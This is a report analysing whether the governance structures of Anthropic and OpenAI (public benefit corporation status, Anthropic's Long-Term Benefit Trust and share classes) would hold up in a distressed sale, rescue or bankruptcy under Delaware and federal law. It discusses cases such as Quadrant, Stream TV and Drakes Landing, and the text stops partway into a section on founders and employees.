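# Whether AI Lab Governance Structures Would Survive a Distressed Sale or Rescue

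## How control of a company shifts when it runs short of cash

An AI lab's governance structure is the set of legal arrangements that determine who appoints its directors and what those directors must weigh. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers of large AI models, both have unusual structures. Each runs its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Each also gives a separate body the power to choose directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. Both are "mission bodies", meant to stop investors from overriding the company's purpose.

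Such arrangements are easiest to defend while investors are competing to put money in. Both labs depend on outside money to pay for computing power, and a lab that is short of cash has much less bargaining power. Ordinary company and bankruptcy law then mostly determines what happens to the mission body. Delaware law governs both labs' internal affairs because they are incorporated there, and federal law governs any bankruptcy.

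### Shares, debt and votes

A company can raise money by selling shares or by borrowing. A share may carry an economic right (a portion of the profits, and of whatever is left if someone buys the company) and a voting right, chiefly the right to elect directors. A lender normally has neither right, but has a contract in which the borrower agrees to repay the loan with interest and makes promises about how it will behave until then. A secured creditor also has a claim on particular assets, the collateral, which it may take if the company does not repay.

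The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document. The Delaware Code requires it to state how many shares of each class the company may issue. Under the Code, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and charters often do. The Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter permits classes with full, limited or no voting power, so voting power can be entirely separate from economic interest. Nonvoting stock carries a claim on profits without a vote. The Delaware Courts have also described companies whose insiders hold "Class B" shares with one vote each and no economic interest, which means a body with no money at stake can choose a company's board.

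Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a charter may give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own account of its company law, explains that the board generally makes the business decisions and that only some major transactions also need shareholders' consent.

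The board can do most of what a company needs to do to raise cash quickly. It can sign contracts and borrow, and it can pledge the company's assets as collateral without shareholders' consent unless the charter requires it. It can issue new shares up to the number the charter authorises, and its judgement of the value received for them is conclusive unless there is actual fraud. If the charter permits this in advance, the board can also create a new class of shares and set its voting rights.

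Shareholders vote on bigger changes, such as amendments to the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must propose the amendment and a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. If the amendment would damage the rights of one class, that class votes separately, even if its shares ordinarily have no vote. If a charter clause requires a supermajority for some act, repealing the clause requires the same supermajority.

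Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, a merger agreement can also replace the surviving company's entire charter if the board and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve. But the merger section does not generally give a class of shareholders the separate vote it would get on a charter amendment that harms it. Shareholders who want that protection in a merger have to get it written into the charter beforehand.

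### Running out of cash and owing too much

Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Quadrant Structured Products Company, Ltd. v. Vertin* (2015), a creditor who sues over the conduct of an insolvent company's directors must show that the company failed at least one of Delaware's two traditional insolvency tests. A company fails the balance-sheet test when its liabilities exceed the reasonable market value of its assets. It fails the cash-flow test when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. An AI lab could easily fail only the cash-flow test, because investors might value it at many times its debts but still refuse to provide the cash for its current computing bill.

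Athilon Capital, the company in *Quadrant*, had the opposite problem. It sold large financial institutions protection against credit losses, backed by about $100 million of shareholders' money and $600 million of long-term debt. After heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis, its accounts showed a net worth of minus $513 million by 2010. But none of its notes matured before 2035, so it had no large repayment to miss and kept operating. An investment firm, EBF, bought much of the debt at a steep discount. Vincent Vertin, the partner in charge, wrote that the price he would pay for the shares was "Probably zero."

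EBF then bought all the shares anyway. According to an internal document, control would let it influence the timing and size of debt repayments, management fees and future dividends. As sole shareholder, it reconstituted the board. Voting rights can be valuable even when a share's economic rights are worthless, and anyone rescuing an AI lab would have the same reason to want them.

Insolvency by itself has a limited effect on directors' duties. The Delaware Court of Chancery reads a 2007 ruling by the state's supreme court to mean that those duties do not begin to shift in a "zone of insolvency" before the company is actually insolvent. Once it is insolvent, the directors run it for the benefit of its creditors as well as its shareholders. Creditors may then sue the directors on the company's behalf, but not directly on their own. The directors need not shut the business down, and if they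 keep it going in good faith, they are not liable merely because the losses grow. These are the rules for ordinary corporations; a PBC's directors must also balance other interests. None of these rules removes a mission body's directors from their seats, and the pressure on them comes instead from whoever has the money the company needs.

### The stages of distress

A company is in distress when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or soon will not be able to. Distress tends to progress from emergency funding to a negotiated sale, then to enforcement by secured creditors, and then to Chapter 11. In Chapter 11, a US court process, the company keeps operating while it restructures its debts or sells its business. Companies sometimes skip stages, and at each stage all parties bargain with the next one in mind.

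A company short of cash first looks for emergency money, which can come from new shares, a loan, a customer's prepayment or a supplier willing to be paid later. The board decides, and can do so in a day, because directors may act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. Shareholders can refuse only if they hold a contractual veto or the deal needs something beyond the board's powers, such as more shares than the charter authorises or a change in who elects directors. The rescuer can also refuse, or wait while the company's cash runs down. A company with $6 billion in the bank that loses $1.5 billion a month would run out in four months, but in practice it has less time because suppliers and staff will notice the trouble well before then.

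If no money comes, the board may look for a buyer. A merger needs a shareholder vote, and the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* also requires one for a sale of all or substantially all the company's assets. Shareholders must get at least 20 days' notice of a meeting to vote on either. Holders of nonvoting stock get notice of a merger but cannot vote on it. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware also lets shareholders act by written consent without a meeting, so a company with a few large holders may move faster. Competition regulators may still delay the deal.

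Whether a sale of assets needs a shareholder vote can be uncertain because it depends on the facts of each deal. According to Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide*, judges ask whether the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. But the board clearly has to act first. Shareholders cannot carry out a merger or an asset sale that the directors decline to propose, so a board's refusal has more effect at this stage than at any later one.

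When a company defaults, a secured creditor can sell the collateral without the company's consent or a shareholder vote. The board can also agree, again without a shareholder vote, to transfer the collateral to reduce the debt, provided the collateral is worth no more than the debt cancelled. The loan agreement largely sets the timetable, which may be days or weeks.

Stream TV, an insolvent company, had a charter that required a majority of its Class B shareholders to approve any disposal of substantially all its assets. Its board agreed to transfer its pledged assets to secured creditors without that approval, which led to litigation in Delaware. In 2022 the state's supreme court refused to read an exception for insolvent companies into the shareholder-vote statute, as Stradley's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* reports. The legislature amended the statute the following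 year. If a charter clause giving shareholders a veto over asset sales first took effect on or after 1 August 2023, the veto does not apply to these creditor transfers unless the clause expressly covers them. Whether a mission body with this kind of veto could block such a transfer may therefore depend on the clause's date and wording.

A company can halt the seizure by filing for Chapter 11, which automatically suspends most collection efforts. Management usually stays in place but runs the business as a fiduciary for the creditors. The U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide explains that management needs a judge's permission for new loans and for sales outside the ordinary course of business. Creditors who stand to lose money vote on the plan for repaying them. Only the company may propose that plan for the first 120 days, and the court can extend this period to up to 18 months.

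Those months often exist only in theory. The company needs cash to operate during the case, and its talks with the lenders who will supply it start before the filing, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Life Cycle of a Chapter 11 Debtor Through the Debtors Eyes*. These may be the company's existing lenders. Hearings on the first requests often take place within days, according to JD Supra's *Bradley's Bankruptcy Basics*. A lender who controls the cash can therefore settle a lot before the other creditors have organised.

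### Who gets paid, and in what order

Bankruptcy law ranks everyone with a claim on the company. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the order in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017), a case about a bankrupt trucking company. Secured creditors come first, up to the value of their collateral. Certain wage and tax claims come next, then general unsecured creditors, such as most suppliers. Shareholders come last and receive nothing until everyone above them is paid in full. A Chapter 11 plan can depart from this order if the affected parties consent, but not over the objection of a class of creditors that the departure would hurt.

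Suppose a company's assets sell for $10 billion. It owes $5 billion to lenders whose collateral covers the whole debt, $1 billion in priority wages and taxes, and $8 billion to unsecured creditors. Ignoring the costs of the bankruptcy case, the lenders and the priority claims are paid in full. The unsecured creditors share the remaining $4 billion, or 50 cents on the dollar. The shareholders get nothing, regardless of how many votes their shares carried.

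The ranking affects control because bargaining power tends to follow it. While a company is worth more than its debts, shareholders gain or lose from each decision, and the board has to satisfy them. As the value falls, unsecured creditors take the shareholders' place, and then secured creditors do. A mission body's right to elect directors normally comes attached to shares, which rank last, and a stated public purpose has no rank.

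### What can hold an outsider back

When a rescuer, buyer or creditor wants the lab to do something its mission body opposes, a legal veto is the most direct obstacle. A legal veto is a rule in the charter, a contract or a statute that makes the deal invalid without a particular holder's consent. Stream's Class B vote was one. A veto works quickly, but it covers only the acts it names, and its holder may feel obliged to waive it if the lab would otherwise miss payroll.

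A duty that someone can enforce in court covers more ground but works more slowly. Enforcing it takes someone with the right to sue, the money to do it and the time to wait. Quadrant, a holder of Athilon's notes, sued the directors in October 2011, alleging that they had favoured EBF. In May 2015, after proceedings in the Delaware Supreme Court and New York's highest court, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the case could go forward, but it had not yet decided whether the directors had done anything wrong. Four months earlier, Athilon had paid EBF $179 million for notes with a face value of $194.6 million, which Quadrant alleged brokers were quoting at 52% of face value. A lab with four months of cash cannot wait that long for a judgment, so anyone defending its governance structure would need a court order that stops the deal before it closes.

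Employees and rescuers can also have practical leverage that doesn't depend on legal rights. A creditor can sell a lab's servers, and perhaps its model files, but not its researchers. If they would leave rather than work for the new owner, the owner has a reason to make concessions. This leverage can be stronger than a veto, but it is hard to predict and may favor the rescuer, since employees who hold shares may badly want the rescue. The rescuer usually has more leverage than the employees because it can stop funding the lab.

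### When a structure has survived

A rescue loan can deprive a lab's governance structure of most of its effect without changing the charter. Suppose a lender pays the loan in monthly instalments and may stop them if revenue falls below a target. The mission body still elects the directors, who conclude that a lucrative new model is too dangerous to release. They have the legal right to hold it back, but if they do, revenue will miss the target, the next instalment will not come, and the company will be unable to pay its staff.

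By a fair standard, a governance structure survives only if the mission body still chooses the directors and those directors can still refuse a profitable course of action. They can refuse only if the company would still be operating some months afterward. The charter and the shareholder agreements mostly determine who chooses the directors. Whether the directors can refuse also depends on the loan terms, the bank balance and whether anyone else would lend. If they can refuse but the mission body no longer appoints them, the mission depends on the consciences of the current directors, whom the new owner can replace.

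## Checking what public benefit corporation status requires of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to raise its long-term value for shareholders, and they may benefit others only as a means to that end. A board that turned down a lucrative deal purely for the public's sake would breach this duty. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors refuse a deal for that reason, but it does much less to stop them from accepting one, as most will want to when the company is about to miss payroll.

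### The balancing duty

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law set the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). This subchapter of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, including artistic, medical, economic or technological effects. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) gives Anthropic's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of ...". This purpose is so broad that a board could cite it for releasing a powerful model early or for holding it back.

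Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit named in the charter, but it doesn't assign a weight or a minimum to any of the three. A board that gives the public benefit very little weight in a crisis still appears to meet this duty.

The same section protects directors from lawsuits over how they strike the balance. It treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares this to the business judgment rule, under which courts leave honest and informed business decisions alone. Owning shares in the company does not make a director's decision conflicted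 unless it would in an ordinary company too.

Directors also face little risk of paying damages. Delaware allows a charter to free directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance interests as the statute requires, section 365 does not treat the failure as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. A lab that wanted its directors to face more risk could write into its charter that such a failure does count.

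The reporting duty is light as well. At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses its own objectives and standards for measuring progress, and the statement covers these along with the facts and an assessment of success. The PBC need not publish the statement or hire an outside auditor unless its charter or bylaws require it. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A financially healthy lab could also become insolvent between two statements.

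### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

Listing greatly lowers the threshold for a company as valuable as an AI lab. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Two percent of that is $30 billion, but because the shares now trade on Nasdaq (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), $2 million is enough. At the offering price, that is 24,097 shares, or about one 750,000th of the company. Many investment funds could meet this threshold alone, and so could a group of employees who pooled their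 shares.

Only the 2% rule applies to an unlisted lab, and this would include OpenAI while its shares do not trade on an exchange. At a valuation of $500 billion, for example, the plaintiffs would need to own $10 billion of stock. If distress cut the valuation to $10 billion, they would need $200 million. For a listed company, the threshold stays at $2 million until the company is worth less than $100 million, although the number of shares needed rises as the price falls.

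The right to choose directors does not count towards the threshold for bringing this kind of suit. Ortutay explains that Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights and cannot be sold by the trust. The trust therefore appears unable to sue. The OpenAI Foundation could sue only by relying on the shares it owns in OpenAI Group.

The people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue its directors for neglecting that benefit. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Section 367 allows only shareholders to sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public benefit. Someone injured by a model might still sue the company under other laws, but could not ask a judge to decide whether the board had given humanity enough weight. If beneficiaries could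 bring such suits, a purpose as broad as Anthropic's would allow almost anyone to sue.

Shareholders enforce the board's duty to balance their financial interests with the public's, so they may sue because the board gave the public too little or too much. In a distressed lab, the investors with the most money at risk would have good reason to claim that it gave too much.

### How a company drops the status

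A PBC becomes an ordinary company by amending its charter to remove the public benefit provisions. Until 2020, the statute required approval from holders of two-thirds of the shares. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the legislature removed the supermajority requirement that year for both leaving and adopting the status. The usual majority of the voting stock is now enough unless the charter requires more.

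Under the old rule, a shareholder with just over a third of the votes could stop a company from giving up public benefit corporation status, but blocking the change now takes half. A rescuer who acquired 55% of the votes in an emergency deal could therefore end the status without other shareholders' support, provided the board was willing to propose it. A buyer of all the shares could end it at will, since it would choose the board and be the only voter.

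The 2020 amendments also abolished a special appraisal right. It had let shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC have a court value their shares and receive that sum in cash. Because the right protected only shareholders who opposed PBC status, abolishing it took nothing from those who wanted to keep the status. Section 363, which used to contain these rules, now bars a nonprofit corporation without shareholders from merging with a PBC, which appears to rule out a merger between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

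xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already given up a similar status. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Nevada's rules are in one respect stricter than Delaware's, since the company had to publish a report on its public impact every year, as The Decoder noted at the time. In May 2024 xAI ended the status, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own public mission.

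For more than a year, hardly anyone outside xAI noticed that it had dropped its public benefit corporation status. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen that status, and Musk's lawyer described it that way in a court filing the same month. The change became widely known in August 2025, when CNBC reported on corporate filings uncovered by a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The nonprofit accused xAI of using the status for publicity. Critics also pointed out that xAI had never published an impact report.

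xAI was not in distress, and it was a private company under another state's law, so its case is only a partial guide. It does show how little it takes to end the status when a company's owners agree. An unlisted Delaware company could do the same by filing an amendment with the state, where outsiders would find it only if they went looking. Anthropic could not do it so quietly, because a listed company has to send its shareholders a public proposal before they vote.

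### The best price in a sale

When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, its directors have a narrower job than usual. They must take reasonable steps to get shareholders the best price available, according to Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022). The duty is named after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the cosmetics company Revlon. Under it, a board cannot choose a lower offer because that buyer is more likely to treat employees or the public well.

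Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum. But he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duties. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have taken those doubts into account.

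Lawyers had disagreed since 2014 about how much of *Revlon* applied to a PBC. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued that the new statute plainly displaced it. Frederick Alexander and colleagues thought courts might keep part of it. They thought a judge could still ask whether the board had reasonably pursued the greatest total value, then defer to the board on how to divide that value between shareholders and the public.

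The first written ruling came in July 2026 and concerned the rescue of a PBC that was short of cash. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, took the facts from the complaint, as judges do at that stage. The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise new equity. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock.

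On 20 January the funds offered $15 million. Ten days later, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a condition that they could convert their existing debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the $15.50 that investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

The board formed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, and the committee's financial adviser looked for better offers. The company's lawyer and chief executive recommended a shareholder vote. Holders of more than half the stock objected to the deal in writing and also asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a shareholder vote. The funds lent $28.125 million and received the right to appoint seven directors. MPower also needed the funds' consent to issue shares, borrow,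 merge, change its corporate documents, hire or fire managers, or file for bankruptcy.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued that August, arguing that the directors had breached their *Revlon* duties. Cook dismissed the case, holding that a PBC's directors have no duty to put the best price first, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards on takeovers, writes that directors "can and must" balance these interests.

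*Revlon* also affects how closely judges review a sale. In an ordinary sale of control, a court asks whether the directors acted reasonably, which is a stricter test than the business judgment rule. The test is stricter because even honest directors can have mixed motives when control is at stake. They may favour a buyer who will keep them in their jobs. Directors of a PBC can have the same motives, and they could use a vague public purpose as an excuse. Cook suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable, a test he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. He did not decide whether it applies, because the protection in section 365 was enough to end the case.

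The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, which concerns just one of the three interests directors must balance. They argued too late, and without supporting facts, that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook noted that they could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing. MPower had received money it badly needed, so a sensible person could have approved the deal.

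The ruling also protected the funds. The shareholders had accused them of helping the directors breach their duties, but the law treated those duties as satisfied, so there was no breach to help with. Gibson Dunn notes that a controlling shareholder could still face a separate claim over its own conduct. This protection makes PBC status rather attractive to a rescuer negotiating with an AI lab, since a careful committee of independent directors can protect both sides of the deal.

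*Drakes Landing* both helps and hurts a lab's mission. Directors may turn down the highest bidder because they distrust it. But the same protection covered a board that gave its lenders control of the company over the written objections of most of its shareholders. No one had to prove that the students MPower serves would be better off. The judge also refused to expedite the case, and ruled sixteen months after the deal was signed.

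One trial court decision on an incomplete complaint doesn't settle the law. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into it because the shareholders conceded so much, and a higher court could disagree. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, but says there is little case law on their directors' duties. The gap between PBCs and ordinary companies may also be narrowing. Amendments in 2025 gave directors of all Delaware companies new protection when a disinterested board majority or committee approves a deal, and Greco and Guarnera expect this protection to cover some sales of control that would otherwise face *Revlon* review.

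### When the shareholders' money is gone

MPower was short of cash, but Cook's ruling did not address what the directors of an insolvent PBC owe its creditors. For ordinary companies, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007) that creditors may sue directors only on the company's behalf. The plaintiff held rights to radio spectrum that Clearwire had agreed to acquire, and it sued directors whom Goldman Sachs, Clearwire's main funder, had placed on the board. The court rejected the direct suit because creditors can already protect themselves through their contracts and through fraud and bankruptcy law, and because directors need to be free to negotiate hard with individual creditors.

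When a creditor sues on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company. *Quadrant* (2015) made such suits somewhat easier to bring. The creditor must show that the company was insolvent when the suit began, but doesn't have to show that it stayed insolvent during the suit or had no hope of returning to solvency.

These suits work best against directors who enrich insiders. Quadrant's surviving claims were of that type, since it alleged that Athilon's board had paid the company's owner, EBF, avoidable interest and fees. Earlier in the litigation, the court had dismissed Quadrant's challenge to Athilon's riskier investment strategy, which it regarded as a business judgment. A lab's directors could hope for similar deference if they held back a dangerous model. But Athilon's directors could say that they were trying to increase the company's value, whereas directors who knowingly gave up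 money for the public's benefit would have to rely on the PBC statute.

Suppose an insolvent lab owes $15 billion. One buyer offers $12 billion and plans to scrap the lab's safety testing, while another offers $10 billion and would keep it. The shareholders get nothing either way, but keeping the testing costs the creditors $2 billion.

Section 365 contains no exception for insolvency, so the duty to balance appears to continue. On a literal reading, the shareholders' financial interest no longer favours either bid and the creditors count only as people affected by the company's conduct, so the board could choose the $10 billion offer. A court might instead put the creditors in the shareholders' place, as happens in an ordinary insolvent company. Their $2 billion would then count for more, but the board could still weigh the public benefit against it.

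The creditors would probably go further. They could argue that shareholders accepted lower returns when they bought into a company with a public purpose, whereas lenders never agreed to give up money for that purpose. The lab could reply that its lenders knew they were dealing with a PBC and could have asked for contractual protection. The court gave much the same answer in *Gheewalla*.

The statute's wording favours directors, because it protects them against claims that they breached their duties to "stockholders and the corporation", and a creditor suing on the company's behalf is bringing the corporation's claim. A creditor who owns no shares also cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. But no Delaware court has ruled on whether a PBC's purpose still counts once its shareholders' money is gone. Directors facing that uncertainty and threats of creditor lawsuits may well decide that the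 higher bid is safer for them.

### Permission to refuse

PBC status lets a board refuse a rescue or sale that would damage the company's mission, but almost never requires it to. To win a suit over a deal the board had accepted, a shareholder would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, or made a choice no sensible person would make. The last would be very hard to show for a rescue that pays the staff and keeps the lab's models running. The shareholder would have the best chance against a board whose records showed that it had ignored the public benefit entirely, but competent lawyers will make sure the minutes mention that benefit.

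A charter can require more than the statute does, such as a supermajority vote to drop public benefit corporation status, outside audits or stricter liability for directors. Without such terms, a lab's response to a bad offer depends mostly on who its directors are, and therefore on who can appoint and remove them.

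## Checking who can override or end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board decides whether to accept a rescuer's money, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors. That majority protects the company's mission only while the trust keeps the right to elect it. Several groups, including the trustees themselves, could weaken or end that right.

### The trust and its one share

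The LTBT is a purpose trust, a legal arrangement that serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. It has seats for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July.

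The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, and shareholders have no say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees must give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board, and that they serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. A trustee who falls out with the others could lose the seat within a year.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors through its single Class T share, which has no expiry date. The share carries no vote on other shareholder matters, so the trust does not vote on an ordinary merger or a new issue of shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus also rules out any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can stop company decisions, as the Swiss magazine Bilanz reports in *Wer bei Anthropic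 vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), but only if the directors it elected vote that way.

The trust has not always held the board majority it had the right to elect. It gained its seats in stages, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who followed the appointments, notes that Jay Kreps then stepped down in May. That left directors elected by the trust with three of the six occupied seats, and the trust still had not filled its fourth seat in early October, more than four months later. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

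The same charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. As loops reads it, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, either of which a distressed lab might do. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, or replace them, before a deal closes, but it doesn't let them forbid the deal.

### The charter since the share offering

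Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. That day, in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at the company "actually gets to say no". The offering closed the next day, and a new charter is in force. Zinner puts the money Anthropic will keep from the offering at about $117 billion, against $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months from the end of September. Distress is therefore hypothetical for now, but the new charter would govern a distressed sale or rescue.

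Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the share structure as "novel". Four of the five classes of common stock carry some kind of vote:

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
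| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |

The fifth class, N, is nonvoting stock held mostly by business partners such as Amazon and Google.

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, August 2026) put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. That share, Class F, gives the founders' company, Founder LLC, a majority of the general vote however few ordinary shares they keep. Issuing new stock does not dilute this majority (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that public shareholders generally cannot change the result of any vote.

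An investor who put in emergency money and ended up with 60% of Anthropic's Class A shares would not gain the control that such a stake would bring at an ordinary company. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the investor would have just under 30% of it, and that vote elects only three directors.

The founders direct their share by majority vote, so four of the seven can decide how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, and the investor's 60% of the Class A votes would become 60% of the whole general vote. A split among the founders would therefore help a rescuer a lot, and founders are more likely to split over a rescue than over routine business.

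Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, states that founders leave the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares, or are removed for cause. Class F begins to end once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Lichtenberg adds that the number must stay below three for 90 days. If nobody succeeded them, five departures would be enough to start the process, for example if a rival hired five founders away.

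The public shareholders would then hold the general vote. A new owner of most of the Class A stock still could not replace the three generally elected directors at once. The board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. The trust would keep its four seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders are gone.

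### How shareholders could overrule the trustees

The trust's designers meant its power to have limits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described an override that let a supermajority of shareholders act against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The trust agreement was private, so outsiders could not check the terms.

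Anyone could buy an earlier version of the charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on that version, quotes two alternative tests for changes affecting the trust's stock. Under one, holders of 85% of the general voting power had to agree, not counting the trust's own shares or any nonvoting stock, so anyone with more than 15% could block the change.

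The other test instead required separate approval from the founders, from holders of half the Series A preferred shares (those sold to the earliest outside investors), and from holders of three-quarters of the votes of the other preferred shares. Each of these groups could block a change, but employees who held common stock could not, so founders and investors could together have changed the trust's position against the wishes of the staff. The commentary's author wrote that if Anthropic meant these tests when it spoke of a supermajority, its description was "odd and misleading", but suspected that Anthropic meant a different rule in the trust agreement.

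That suspicion looks right. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. The charter did have a procedure for turning Class T stock into ordinary shares, but it required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement.

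Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published that agreement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus. The charters and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5, and the trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. A stockholders' agreement is also public. That may help with another of loops's worries, that the trust seemed to be party to a private voting agreement that might restrict whom it could appoint. Large parts of the company's commercial contracts remain blacked out.

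Willison (2026) found a public folder of older charters that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. They show that even the company's stated purpose has changed. In 2021 it was to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and the current reference to long-term benefit came later.

The 85% figure still appears in discussions of the trust, but it comes from a superseded charter. The three-group test has almost certainly changed too, because it depended on preferred shareholders and Anthropic's stock is now divided into five classes of common. The new charter and Exhibit 99.1 determine the vote required today. Apparently, the trust's power can still be ended. Reuters reported that Anthropic's filing provides for the possibility that Class T stock goes away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock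 passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but such provisions seldom force a board to protect the mission.

Class F has probably changed the politics of any shareholder override more than a new voting threshold would. If an override still required 85% of the general vote, including the founders' share, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Without the founders, all Class A shareholders together would reach only 49.9%. An override that excluded Class F from the count would still be difficult now that the shares trade publicly, because when a threshold depends on all outstanding votes, as the old one did, every shareholder who doesn't vote in effect votes no.

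### The founders and employees acting together

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The best-documented basis for that reading concerns one board seat.

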